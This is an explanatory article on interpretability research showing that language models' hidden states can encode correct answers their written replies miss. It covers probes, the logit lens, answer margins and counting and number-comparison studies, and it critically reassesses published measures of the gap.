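# Why language models can hold a correct answer internally and fail to say it

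## How a hidden state becomes a word

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every piece of text in a fixed vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece each time. In between the input text and the probabilities, the network computes long lists of numbers. Researchers have repeatedly found that these numbers can contain the right answer to a question even when the written reply is wrong. For example, a model asked how many cats a paragraph mentions may write 3, even though a simple formula applied to its internal numbers gives the correct answer, 5. Explaining such an error requires finding the step at which the correct answer was lost.

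### From text to scores

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies by model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a stack of layers revises that vector one layer at a time. The vector at a given layer and position in the text is called a hidden state. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers, hidden states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist.

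Each layer adds something to the vector and passes it on. Part of what it adds comes from attention, a mechanism that brings in information from earlier positions. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last position of the prompt, so information can influence that word only if it reaches that position by the final layer. If a number is stored in the hidden states over the word "cats" and is never copied to a later position, it has no effect on the reply.

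At the top of the stack is the output head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Write w_t for the row that belongs to token t, and h for the last hidden state after a final rescaling. The token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the two:

logit(t) = w_t · h

That is, multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The score is high when h points the same way as w_t, and any part of h at right angles to w_t contributes nothing to it. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

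p(t) = exp(logit(t)) / Σ_s exp(logit(s))

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Softmax keeps the tokens in order, and only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them changes no probability. The program then takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next.

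Suppose now that a question has two possible answers, YES and NO. The difference between their logits is the answer margin:

m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = (w_YES − w_NO) · h

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) point out in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that if the model may only answer YES or NO, its answer depends on the sign of a single number. That number is a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state, which may have 4,096 entries in an 8-billion-parameter model. The weights, w_YES − w_NO, give the readout direction, and training fixed them before anyone asked the question.

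### Linear probes

A researcher can also take a different weighted sum of the hidden state, using a small classifier called a linear probe. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe that computes σ(w · h + b), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 so that the result can serve as a probability. To train the probe, the researcher runs the language model on labeled examples, stores the hidden states, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The language model does not change. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the sample, and the researcher tunes the penalty's strength on separate data. For a quantity such as a count, the researcher uses linear regression instead of a classifier.

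Cruder methods work about as well. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) take fifty questions, average the difference between the hidden states for right and wrong answers, and use the result as w. A fully trained probe on the same examples came within 2.1 percentage points of this method.

A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is not evidence, because a linear classifier with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,000 examples, including a random one. Only accuracy on held-out items counts, and the choice of split matters. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) studies video models that count repeated exercises. It puts all clips from the same source video on the same side of the split, because otherwise the probe could get the count right by matching the gym to one in its training clips. Villuri and colleagues use 30 forms of logical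 proof, each written out in 20 subject areas. They train on 29 forms, test on the remaining one, and repeat until each form has been held out once.

Another check is to retrain the probe on shuffled labels. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal did this with Cosmos-Reason2-8B, the probe missed the true count by an average of 6.57 repetitions, no better than guessing, compared with 2.49 with the real labels. Belinkov (2021) reviews such controls in *Probing Classifiers* and warns that, even with them, a good probe score shows that the information is in the hidden state but not whether the model uses it.

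Accuracy is the share of items a probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the cutoff between yes and no. AUC, short for area under the curve, doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance. The same probe can look different on the two measures. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the probe of Villuri and colleagues has an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%.

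For regressions the usual measure is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A high R² can make a counting probe look more accurate than it is. If the true counts are spread evenly from 1 to 9 and a probe has an R² of 0.95, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 0.58, more than half an item. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding then gives the right whole number only about 61% of the time. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that the noise exceeded half an item in most of the places measured, which is too much for a linear readout alone to count exactly.

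### From the middle layers to the written reply

Researchers usually look for an answer no earlier than a middle layer, where they train a probe on the hidden state. Without training anything, they can also apply the model's output head directly to that hidden state, as if it came from the final layer. This is the logit lens, introduced in nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT*. When GPT-2 has read "an aut" in a passage about GPT-3, the lens shows an intermediate layer favouring "oreceptor" and later layers shifting to the correct "oregressive".

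The logit lens works, within limits, because each layer adds to the vector and so tends to keep its coordinates. nostalgebraist notes that a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and do the same computation, yet yield only nonsense through the lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the lens's uninterpretable results at early layers to the assumption that coordinates stay the same across layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that what the lens extracts varies across models and layers. A right answer in the lens is therefore informative, since the output head could use it in that form, but its absence is only weak evidence that the model lacks the answer.

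The next measurement is the answer margin, which is calculated from the final scores. The evaluator can then use restricted choice, picking the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set, or check which token scores highest in the entire vocabulary. The last measurement is free generation, in which the model writes as it normally would and a person or program looks for an answer in the text.

The following table gives these readings for Qwen3-8B on two tasks. In the counting task, from *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026), the model reads a passage and gives the number of times something occurs in it, from 1 to 9. In the logic task, from Villuri and colleagues, it judges whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and half of the conclusions do.

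| Reading point | Counting task | Logic task |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 98.7% correct after rounding | AUC 0.989 |
| Answer margin | – | AUC 0.980 |
| Restricted choice | 13.7% correct (nine digits) | 94.3% correct (YES or NO) |
| Top token in the whole vocabulary | 0.0% correct | – |
| Free generation | 7.2% correct | 84.8% correct |

The difference between two rows can't measure hidden knowledge when the rows use different units, as with an AUC of 0.980 and an accuracy of 94.3%. Chance accuracy also varies between rows. Guessing among nine digits gives 11%, so 13.7% is barely above chance, whereas guessing between YES and NO gives 50%.

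Even the order of the rows holds only in part. The margin is a fixed function of the final hidden state, and the restricted choice is a fixed function of the margin, so each step can lose information but not add any. Free generation is not part of that chain. It can do worse than restricted choice for trivial reasons. In the logic task, 113 of the 1,200 free replies contained neither YES nor NO, and the evaluators counted them as wrong. Free generation can also do better, because the network runs again for every token the model writes, which adds computation. Given 2,048 tokens to reason in, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 90.2% on the logic task, about what a probe got from its hidden states with no reasoning.

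Restricted choice is a family of methods. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) distinguishes scoring the letters A to D after showing the options, scoring each answer's full text without showing the options, and a hybrid that shows the options and scores the full texts. Full-text scores need a correction for length, since every extra token lowers the total. The method matters whenever someone reports that a probe beats the model's own answer. Armstrong and colleagues tested five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on science questions. They found that their direction picked the right answer 9.7 to 32.0 points more often than the model's own full-text probabilities did. A lead over full-text scoring does not by itself imply a lead over lettered options, where the model sees the alternatives before it answers.

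The probabilities a model assigns to the answer letters don't reliably match the answer it writes. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that Gemma-7B-Instruct scores 30.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the evaluator reads the first token's probabilities, and 50.8% when the evaluator reads the written answer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the figures are 53.2% and 53.6%. Prompt wording and reply length matter at least as much. Garcia's greedy-decoding baselines for Qwen3-8B on counting range from 0.1% to 38.8% depending on the set-up, and Garcia tells readers not to compare them.

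The fairest comparison changes only the weighted sum. Khoshnoodi and Bargal come close to this. Their probe takes the final layer's state at the last prompt token, which is the state the output head uses, and both are linear, so the probe has no extra computing power. On real videos showing 1 to 20 repetitions, the probe for Qwen3-VL-8B was off by 3.05 on average and the model's own answer by 7.88. The probe still has one advantage, because it was trained on 1,000 labelled clips only to count repetitions, while the output head has to work for every sentence the model might write. Garcia's regression probes are further from the ideal because they use an average over the positions where the counted thing appears, and the output head never receives those positions directly.

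### A model with two numbers

A toy example separates the ways in which an answer can go missing. Let the final hidden state have just two entries, h = (v, 2). The first is +1 when the claim in question is true and −1 when it is false. The second is the same for every claim. Let the output rows be

YES = (0.2, 1) and NO = (−0.2, −1).

For a true claim, YES scores 0.2 + 2 = 2.2 and NO scores −2.2, a margin of 4.4. For a false claim, the scores are 1.8 and −1.8, a margin of 3.6. Both margins are positive, so the model answers YES to everything, with a probability of 98.8% for true claims and 97.3% for false ones. On a balanced test it gets half the questions right, the same as guessing. Yet every true claim has a larger margin than every false one, so the AUC of the margin is 1. The errors come from a misplaced threshold, and moving it from 0 to 4 makes every answer correct. The margins average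 4 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so the threshold offset is ten standard deviations. Villuri and colleagues measured an offset of 4.6 in a real model that answered YES every time.

If 0.2 is changed to 0 in both rows, the margin is 4 for every claim, so no threshold can separate true claims from false ones. The hidden state is unchanged, and a probe with weights (1, 0) still reads v without error. The answer lies in a direction that neither row reads. Garcia gives the same diagnosis for counting, where the directions that carry the count are almost at right angles to the rows for the digits.

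Real models fall between these two versions, and the angle between the readout direction and the truth direction is not enough to tell which one a model is closer to. In the first version, the readout direction is (0.4, 2), and its cosine with the truth direction (1, 0) is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The margin still ranks the claims perfectly because nothing else in the state varies. If the second entry also varies from claim to claim, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the AUC of the margin drops to about 0.61, even though the output rows are unchanged. A probe on v is unaffected. Villuri and colleagues therefore compare the AUC of the margin with that of a probe. If both are high and the answers are still at chance, the problem is the threshold, and if only the probe's is high, the problem is the direction.

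Finally, if v is removed, the state is the same for all claims, so neither the margin nor a probe can separate true claims from false ones, and the answer is absent. With a real model, this conclusion is always slightly uncertain, because a linear probe can miss what a more complicated formula would detect. For example, if a state held two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the claim were true exactly when their product was +1, no weighted sum of the two would rank true claims above false ones better than chance, but multiplying them would give the answer every time.

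## How large the gap is, and what a probe score proves

To put a number on what a model holds but fails to output, a researcher first has to decide what counts as knowing an answer. A single reply is weak evidence, since it can change with the wording of the question or the luck of sampling. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge by ranking instead. They take a question, some correct answers, some plausible wrong answers, and a scoring method, meaning any rule that uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact under that method is

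K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

This is close to an AUC, but within one question, so a scoring method gains nothing by telling easy questions from hard ones.

### Facts that a model ranks first and never writes

Suppose someone asks a model who wrote *The Salt Orchard*, a novel by Marta Velde (both invented for this example). The model assigns a probability to each of five candidate answers, and a probe scores the same five, as follows.

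| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivo Lanz | no | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Marta Velde | yes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Petra Holm | no | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Tomas Reed | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| M. Velde | yes | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. By output probability, "Marta Velde" ranks above Holm and Reed, and "M. Velde" ranks above none of the wrong answers, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. By probe score, "Marta Velde" ranks above all three wrong answers and "M. Velde" ranks above two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The gap is 50 points, or 150% in relative terms, because 5/6 is two and a half times 2/6. Gekhman and colleagues say a model has hidden knowledge when a method that uses hidden states gives a significantly higher average K than any method that uses only output probabilities.

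They ran this calculation on about 1,700 questions that asked for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, and a second language model judged which were correct. If the dataset's own answer was not among the samples, they added it. They scored the answers with three methods based on output probabilities: the probability of the answer's full text, that probability corrected for length, and the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. They compared these methods with a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and the answer together.

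The probe gave the highest K for every model and every type of question. Its relative lead over the best output-based method averaged 14% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 48% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 57% for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an average of 40%. For Qwen3-32B, with 200 samples per question, the lead was 12.5%. The best output-based method was always the "True" question. Llama's gap is so small because, when it is given a proposed answer, its output probabilities reflect much of the knowledge it fails to produce unprompted.

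One question in the study was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma-2-9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo Buses" almost none, and in 1,000 samples it never wrote "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of all four wrong candidates, so its K was 1. K was 0.375 when the candidates were ranked by output probability and 0.625 when they were ranked by the "True" question.

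The example is less clear-cut than it looks. The judge also accepted "Volvo", which the model did sample. The probe scored "Volvo" at 0.080 and the best wrong answer, "BMW Group", at 0.065, so the perfect K depends on a difference of 0.015. K measures only ranking, so it is perfect here even though the same probe, used as a yes-or-no classifier with a cutoff of 0.5, would have rejected every candidate. Even "Volvo Buses" scored only 0.465.

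Stronger cases come from the 56% of questions for which all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of the questions, the model never sampled the right answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Luck is an unlikely explanation because the lists of candidates were long, averaging more than 200 for the spouse questions.

A large gap in K can still mean a small gain in correct answers. The three models' greedy replies were right for 21.2% of the questions on average. Choosing the one of 1,000 samples with the highest output probability raised accuracy to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when Gekhman and colleagues added the right answer to the candidates wherever the model had failed to sample it. On these questions, then, the models' main difficulty was sampling the right answer.

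### Numbers, repetitions and grammar

The gap is much wider in number comparison, which looks like an easier task. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers was larger, with one in scientific notation (for example, 5.7 × 10² or 580). The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation. In mixed notation, with one worked example in the prompt, they answered correctly between 50.0% and 70.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A linear classifier on the hidden state at the end of the question picked the larger number for 93.5% to 98.9% of the pairs.

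Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B named the second number almost every time, whatever the values were. Yet a linear regression on Mistral-7B's hidden states recovered the size of a number with a median error of 2.3% in the templated questions and 19% in real scientific papers. Larger models state the comparison correctly more often. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose hidden states outsiders can't inspect, scored 94.2%.

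In video, the gap depends on how high the model has to count. Khoshnoodi and Bargal built the RepProbe benchmark from 42,000 clips, each with 1 to 20 repetitions of an action. On real clips with 1 to 6 repetitions, Qwen3-VL-8B's answer was within one of the true count 58.9% of the time, and so was the probe's. On clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the model's answer was that close 4.7% of the time and the probe's 39.4%. For Cosmos-Reason2-8B on the same high counts, the rates were 19.4% for the model's answer and 45.6% for the probe's.

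A program that ignored the video and answered "10" for every clip in the balanced test set would be off by 5.0 repetitions on average. Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were less accurate than that, with an average error of 7.88. The probe's average error was 3.05, which is better than the constant answer but still far from an exact count. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal restricted the choice to the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL-8B's answers clustered on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2-8B's on "eighteen".

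A gap can also exist between two kinds of output, which can be measured without a probe. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, tested models in 101 languages on pairs of sentences that differ in one inflection, such as "the points system acts" and "the points system act". They checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability, then showed it both sentences and asked which was correct. They call the difference in accuracy between the two tests the inarticulate gap.

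In the version of Gemma 3 trained to follow instructions, the gap in the seven languages with the most text on the web shrank from 22.8 points at 1 billion parameters to 3.8 points at 27 billion. In the 36 languages with the least text, it barely changed, going from 3.5 to 4.7 points. The gap in those 36 languages is small because the model has little knowledge of them that it could fail to express. Even at 27 billion parameters, it preferred the grammatical sentence only 61.7% of the time, which is not far above chance.

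The gap partly measures the ability to follow the question's format. The smallest Gemma 3 model without any instruction training had a gap of 47.3 points in the best-resourced languages, and such a model would not be expected to handle "respond with 1 or 2" well. In Gemma 4 31B the gap is negative, with averages over all languages of 82.3% on the direct question and 76.1% by sentence probabilities. Before instruction training, these scores were 84.4% and 85.6%. The sign changed because instruction training lowered the sentence-probability score more than the direct-question score, rather than because the model became better at explaining itself.

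### Clinical hazards: a subtraction that doesn't work

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model's replies flagged 65 of the 144, a sensitivity of 45.1%. A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract the sensitivity from the AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, the most dramatic figure in this literature. Their main purpose was to test whether interpretability methods could repair the missed cases, and the methods mostly could not.

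The two percentages measure different things. AUROC doesn't depend on any cutoff, whereas sensitivity is the share of hazards above one cutoff. If someone raised the probe's cutoff until it flagged only 45.1% of the hazards, its AUROC would still be 98.2%, and subtracting its sensitivity from its AUROC would give a 53-point gap between the probe and itself. Sensitivity also ignores false alarms, so a system that called every message hazardous would score 100%, higher than the probe's 98.2%.

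Comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96.3% of the cases correctly. The model flagged 65 hazards and passed 216 of the 256 harmless cases, so it got 281 of 400 right, or 70.3%. The gap in accuracy is therefore 26 points, half the published figure.

Some of that 26-point gap comes from errors in the scoring software. It searched for phrases such as "call your doctor", but the model was addressing a care coordinator and often recommended contacting the patient's provider, which the software missed. With a better list of phrases, the model's measured sensitivity rose to 72.9%. If the new list added no false alarms, the model's accuracy would be about 80%, and the gap would shrink to 16 points.

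The probe could also have used writing style to identify hazards. A single physician wrote 200 of the study's texts, and 132 of those contain hazards. The other 200 are real messages from patients' records, and only 12 of those do. A rule based only on style, which flagged everything the physician wrote, would be right in 320 cases out of 400, or 80%. The probe did better than that, but its AUROC was already 96.4% at the first layer that Basu and colleagues probed, where the model has done very little processing. Most of what the probe needed was close to the surface of the text, so it is an overstatement to call it the model's knowledge of clinical danger.

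### Does the probe find the answer or work it out?

A probe can succeed even when the hidden state contains only the information needed to work out an answer. For example, a model might store the logarithms of two numbers, a and b, in a hidden state without ever comparing them. A linear probe with weights of +1 and −1 can still compute log a − log b, and the sign of the result shows which number is larger.

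The number-comparison study partly tests whether the model or the probe makes the comparison. Yuchi and colleagues used regression to estimate each number's size and then compared the two estimates. This worked no better than chance when the numbers differed by less than about 15%, because the estimates were too noisy. A classifier trained directly on the comparison stayed much more accurate on close pairs in four of the seven models. They infer that those four models carry out the comparison internally. This is reasonable, but a classifier trained to find the boundary might also beat a regression that has to fit numbers of every size. For the other three models, the probe may be doing the subtraction.

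Addition is a harder case, and Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested the objection head-on. They gave the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and took its hidden states at the equals sign. The set was balanced, so that the model got the first digit wrong in half of the sums. An ordinary linear regression could not recover the correct first digit at any layer. A probe that treats the digits as positions on a clock face could. It computes two weighted sums of the hidden state, takes them as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle θ into a digit:

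digit = 10 · θ / 2π

In the last layers, this probe and two more flexible ones found the correct first digit over 90% of the time. They did about as well at predicting the digit the model would write.

If the probes were adding the numbers themselves, they should succeed at any layer where both numbers are available. Sun and colleagues found that a small neural network could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the correct sum became readable with high accuracy only in much deeper layers. The model's layers in between therefore brought the state closer to the sum.

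Sun and colleagues think it most plausible that the probe refines partial, noisy information about the result. They do not claim that the hidden state contains a clean copy of the correct answer. Partial information can help a lot on this task, because the first digit of a three-digit sum is either the sum of the two first digits or one more than that. For random numbers, a probe with access to the first digits but no information about the carry would be right about half the time. Even weak information about the carry would make it much more accurate.

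Khoshnoodi and Bargal used shuffled labels as a control, but this control can't show whether a probe reads a finished sum from the model or does the addition itself. When labels are random, nothing a probe learns in training applies to new items, so no probe, however powerful, can beat chance on them. Both kinds of probe would therefore pass the check. A failed check would reveal a leak between the training and test items.

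A stricter form, called a control task, assigns a random label to each recurring item, such as each word in the vocabulary, and keeps that label the same in training and testing. A probe can score well on it only by memorising the labels, and a probe that can do this is powerful enough that a high score on the real task means less. If a probe scores poorly on the control and well on the real task, the hidden states must make the real task easy. That rules out memorisation, but a probe too weak to memorise a vocabulary can still compute the answer itself, for example by subtracting two numbers.

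Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text tests whether the hidden states add anything to the words themselves. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Structured but Silent*, using requests to an AI assistant. Their probes predicted whether a request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probes got all three right for 92.5% to 94.8% of 920 requests, and the same models did substantially worse when they had to classify the requests in words. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes beat the best text-only classifier by 19.6 to 23.6 points. One of these requests mentions a report called "Current Stock", which suggests a live inventory, but already includes the number the user wants. A probe that grades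 a model's finished answers needs a similar baseline, built from visible features of the answer such as its length.

### Unequal training and better calibration

Almost every comparison so far is between a probe trained for the task and a model that has not been. The probe learns which distinction the researcher has in mind from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, while the model gets only a prompt, perhaps with one example.

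In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) compared probes with the models' own answers on three sets of two-choice questions, using two older models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion). The probes did better in every case. For GPT-J, the lead was 0.7 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions from web searches, and 20.6 points on CREAK, a set of true and false claims. To give the model the same advantage as the probe, they then fine-tuned GPT2-XL, continuing its training on correct question–answer pairs. The fine-tuned model's answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on science questions and 4.0 points on CREAK, but lost to it by 1.7 points on BoolQ.

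The number-comparison study allows the same check with newer models. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons.

| Model | In words, one example | In words, after fine-tuning | Probe on original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 86.7 | 95.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 84.1 | 97.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.8 | 94.4 | 98.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 55.1 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
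| Mistral-7B | 50.0 | 95.7 | 96.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 53.4 | 87.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0 | 96.2 | 98.9 |
| Average | 57.3 | 91.6 | 96.4 |

When the model, like the probe, is trained on the task, the average gap falls from 39 points to 5, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers become more accurate than the probe's. The original gap was still real, because before fine-tuning the models answered at close to chance while their hidden states separated the pairs. But fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it may have taught the model something about numbers as well as how to report it. Yuchi and colleagues also added the probe's error to the training objective, so that training rewarded hidden states from which a linear probe could read the comparison. Verbal accuracy rose in six of the seven models, to an average of 94.8%.

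Liu and colleagues offered calibration as a further explanation for the probes' lead. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns a probability of 70%, about 70% are right. Imagine 100 hard questions on which a model gives its answers 90% confidence and gets 50 right, while a probe gives its preferred answers 55% confidence and gets 55 right. The probe is only five points more accurate, and the larger difference is that its confidence matches its accuracy. This result wouldn't show that the model holds the correct answers internally and fails to output them.

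Most disagreements in their data were of this kind, or were cases where either the probe or the model's output was uncertain and the other was confidently right. Combining the probe's probabilities with the model's gave better accuracy than the probe alone in four of six combinations of model and dataset, which suggests that the model's output carried information that the probe missed. Cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe confidently right were rare except on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors of its own. Liu and colleagues used only one prompt per experiment and thought that a better one could change the results, especially on CREAK.

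The calibration objection applies only partly to the later studies of facts. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, so a general sense of which questions are hard can't raise K. The objection can't explain the number comparisons either, since a probe that is right 95% of the time is not just reflecting uncertainty between two answers.

### Detecting an error without predicting a wrong answer

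Even a probe that passes every check may be measuring something other than knowledge of the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested four Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, on word problems that take two to four steps of arithmetic. They put a wrong result into an earlier step of the conversation, such as 97 for 12 × 8, and let the model continue.

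In experiments by Goel and colleagues, a linear probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five set-ups. Keeping all versions of a problem on the same side of the train-test split changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. Training on four types of error and testing on a fifth still gave an AUROC above 0.91, even when the unseen type was a result off by one.

Then they used the same probe score on the corrupted problems alone, to predict which ones the model would get wrong after getting the clean version right. The AUROC fell to between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance level. In another experiment, they had the model redo the corrupted step. The probe then flagged 32% to 39% of the corrupted problems, down from 96% to 100%, but the final answers were no more accurate.

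Hidden states may still contain signs of a coming mistake. Goel and colleagues trained their probe to separate corrupted from clean contexts, so when nearly every corrupted context gets a high score, there is no reason to expect the scores to distinguish failures from recoveries. Sun and colleagues trained probes directly to predict whether Gemma 2 2B would get the first digit right, and most of those probes were correct more than 90% of the time on a balanced set. The tasks also differ. The models in Goel and colleagues' study solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even with a clean context, so the corruption could have caused few of the failures.

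Given this result, we can't infer that a model knows the right answer and fails to say it just because its hidden state registers that something is wrong. A state can register that 97 doesn't fit with 12 × 8 without containing the final answer to a four-step problem. The detection may also be shallower than it sounds, because most of the signal at the last token of the prompt appeared after a single layer, which is very little computation for checking a calculation.

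### Which measurements hold up

Repeated-action counting withstands these objections best, because the probe has no more computing power than the output head. Khoshnoodi and Bargal also checked whether the probe was only reading the length of the clip. For Cosmos-Reason2-8B, a predictor that used only the length had an average error of 57% of the true count, compared with 30% for the probe. They also made 10,000 artificial clips in which a shape flashes, bounces or changes colour. Every clip lasts four seconds, and none has a recognisable setting such as a gym. The probes for the two models came within one of the true count on 91.4% and 92.5% of these clips, while the models' own answers did so on 16.1% and 17.5%. The probe's training is still an advantage, but it matters less here. Apart from the final rescaling, putting the probe's weights into twenty rows of the output head would make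 the model give the probe's answers without changing its hidden state.

The results on the factual questions are sound evidence that the facts are in the model. No person or product in the probe's 2,000 training examples reappears as the subject or answer of a test question, so the probe can't have learned from them who makes a particular bus. The size of the gap is less certain. Gekhman and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound because a better probe might find more. But their definition requires the probe to beat every possible method based on output probabilities, and they tried only three, none of them trained. A better prompt or some fine-tuning could shrink the 40% gap. The finding that some right answers never appeared in 1,000 samples is stronger, because it concerns what the model generates under an ordinary prompt, and a trained scoring method wouldn't change that.

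For numbers in mixed notation, the hidden states clearly contain enough information to tell which is larger, and in four of the seven models they probably contain the comparison itself. The 39-point gap describes how these models respond to a prompt with one example, not a fixed limit on what they can put into words. The inarticulate gap is a valid comparison of two outputs, but it gives no evidence about hidden states. In Gemma 3, it nearly closes in larger models for the languages where it was sizable in small ones. In the clinical study, at most 26 of the 53 points are a difference in accuracy. Basu and colleagues report the probe's accuracy only for all 400 texts together, not separately for the physician's texts and the real messages, so we can't tell how many of those 26 points reflect medical knowledge.

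## When the answer lies in a direction the output head does not read

Some video models miscount repetitions even though a linear probe can find the count in the hidden state that their output head uses. The later layers also preserve the count. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Khoshnoodi and Bargal's probe had an average error of 2.97 repetitions at layer 18 and 3.05 at the final layer. The output head's rows for the numbers must therefore weight the hidden state badly for this task. To explain why this happens when models count in text, Garcia proposes that the model stores the count along a direction almost at right angles to the digits' output rows, and that ordinary training keeps it there.

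### Garcia's counting experiment

Each prompt contains a short passage and a question such as "How many cats are in the passage? Answer with just the number." The passages also mention similar animals, such as dogs, as distractors. The first set has 4,320 prompts with counts of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 12. To test the model's answers, Garcia used counts from 1 to 9, because each of these is a single token. Garcia worked mostly with Qwen3-8B and repeated experiments on Pythia-410M, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-14B.

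The probes are ridge regressions, which are linear regressions with a penalty on large weights. The first kind used the hidden state averaged over the words for the counted animal. Its R² reached 0.997, which means a typical error of about 0.2 for these counts, so rounding its prediction nearly always gives the right number. A second probe used only the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 2. Its R² was 0.993, and rounding gave the right number 96.0% of the time.

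A count that is readable at layer 2 may still be lost before the final layer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reports results for six open models on counts just beyond what each could handle reliably. At an early layer, the probe's estimate rose with each extra item in all six models, though barely in one. At the last layer measured, it fell in all six. In the range Garcia tested, the count does reach the final layer. A linear classifier on Qwen3-8B's final-layer states picked the right digit for every test prompt, whereas the digit rows of the model's own output head picked it 10% of the time.

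Garcia then measured the angle between the probe's weight vector and the output rows for the number tokens. The measure is the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths. Ignoring its sign, the cosine averaged 0.016 and was at most 0.032 at every layer. In a space with d dimensions, the average for two random directions is about

√(2 / πd)

which is 0.012 for the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3-8B. The count direction is therefore hardly better aligned with the digit rows than a random direction would be. High dimension does not force this result. A probe trained to predict the token that the model was about to write had a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows.

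In Qwen3-14B, the cosine was 0.006, which is 0.57 times the chance value. This result is too weak to support Garcia's conclusion that the obstruction gets worse with scale. A random direction has a cosine that small with a given row about a third of the time, and the digit rows are too similar to count as nine separate tests.

### What a working readout needs

Suppose the final hidden state has two entries, h = (n, 1), where n is the count and the 1 is the same for every prompt. Give the digit k the output row (k, −k²/2). Its score is then

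logit_k = k·n − k²/2

For n = 3, the digits 2, 3 and 4 score 4, 4.5 and 4, so 3 scores highest. This works for every count, because digit k scores n²/2 − (n − k)²/2. The first term is the same for all digits, and the subtracted term is smallest when k = n.

The digit rows must therefore have components along the count direction that increase from one digit to the next, and a constant part that penalises the larger digits. If every row had the same component along the count direction, a higher count would raise all nine scores equally and the highest-scoring digit would stay the same.

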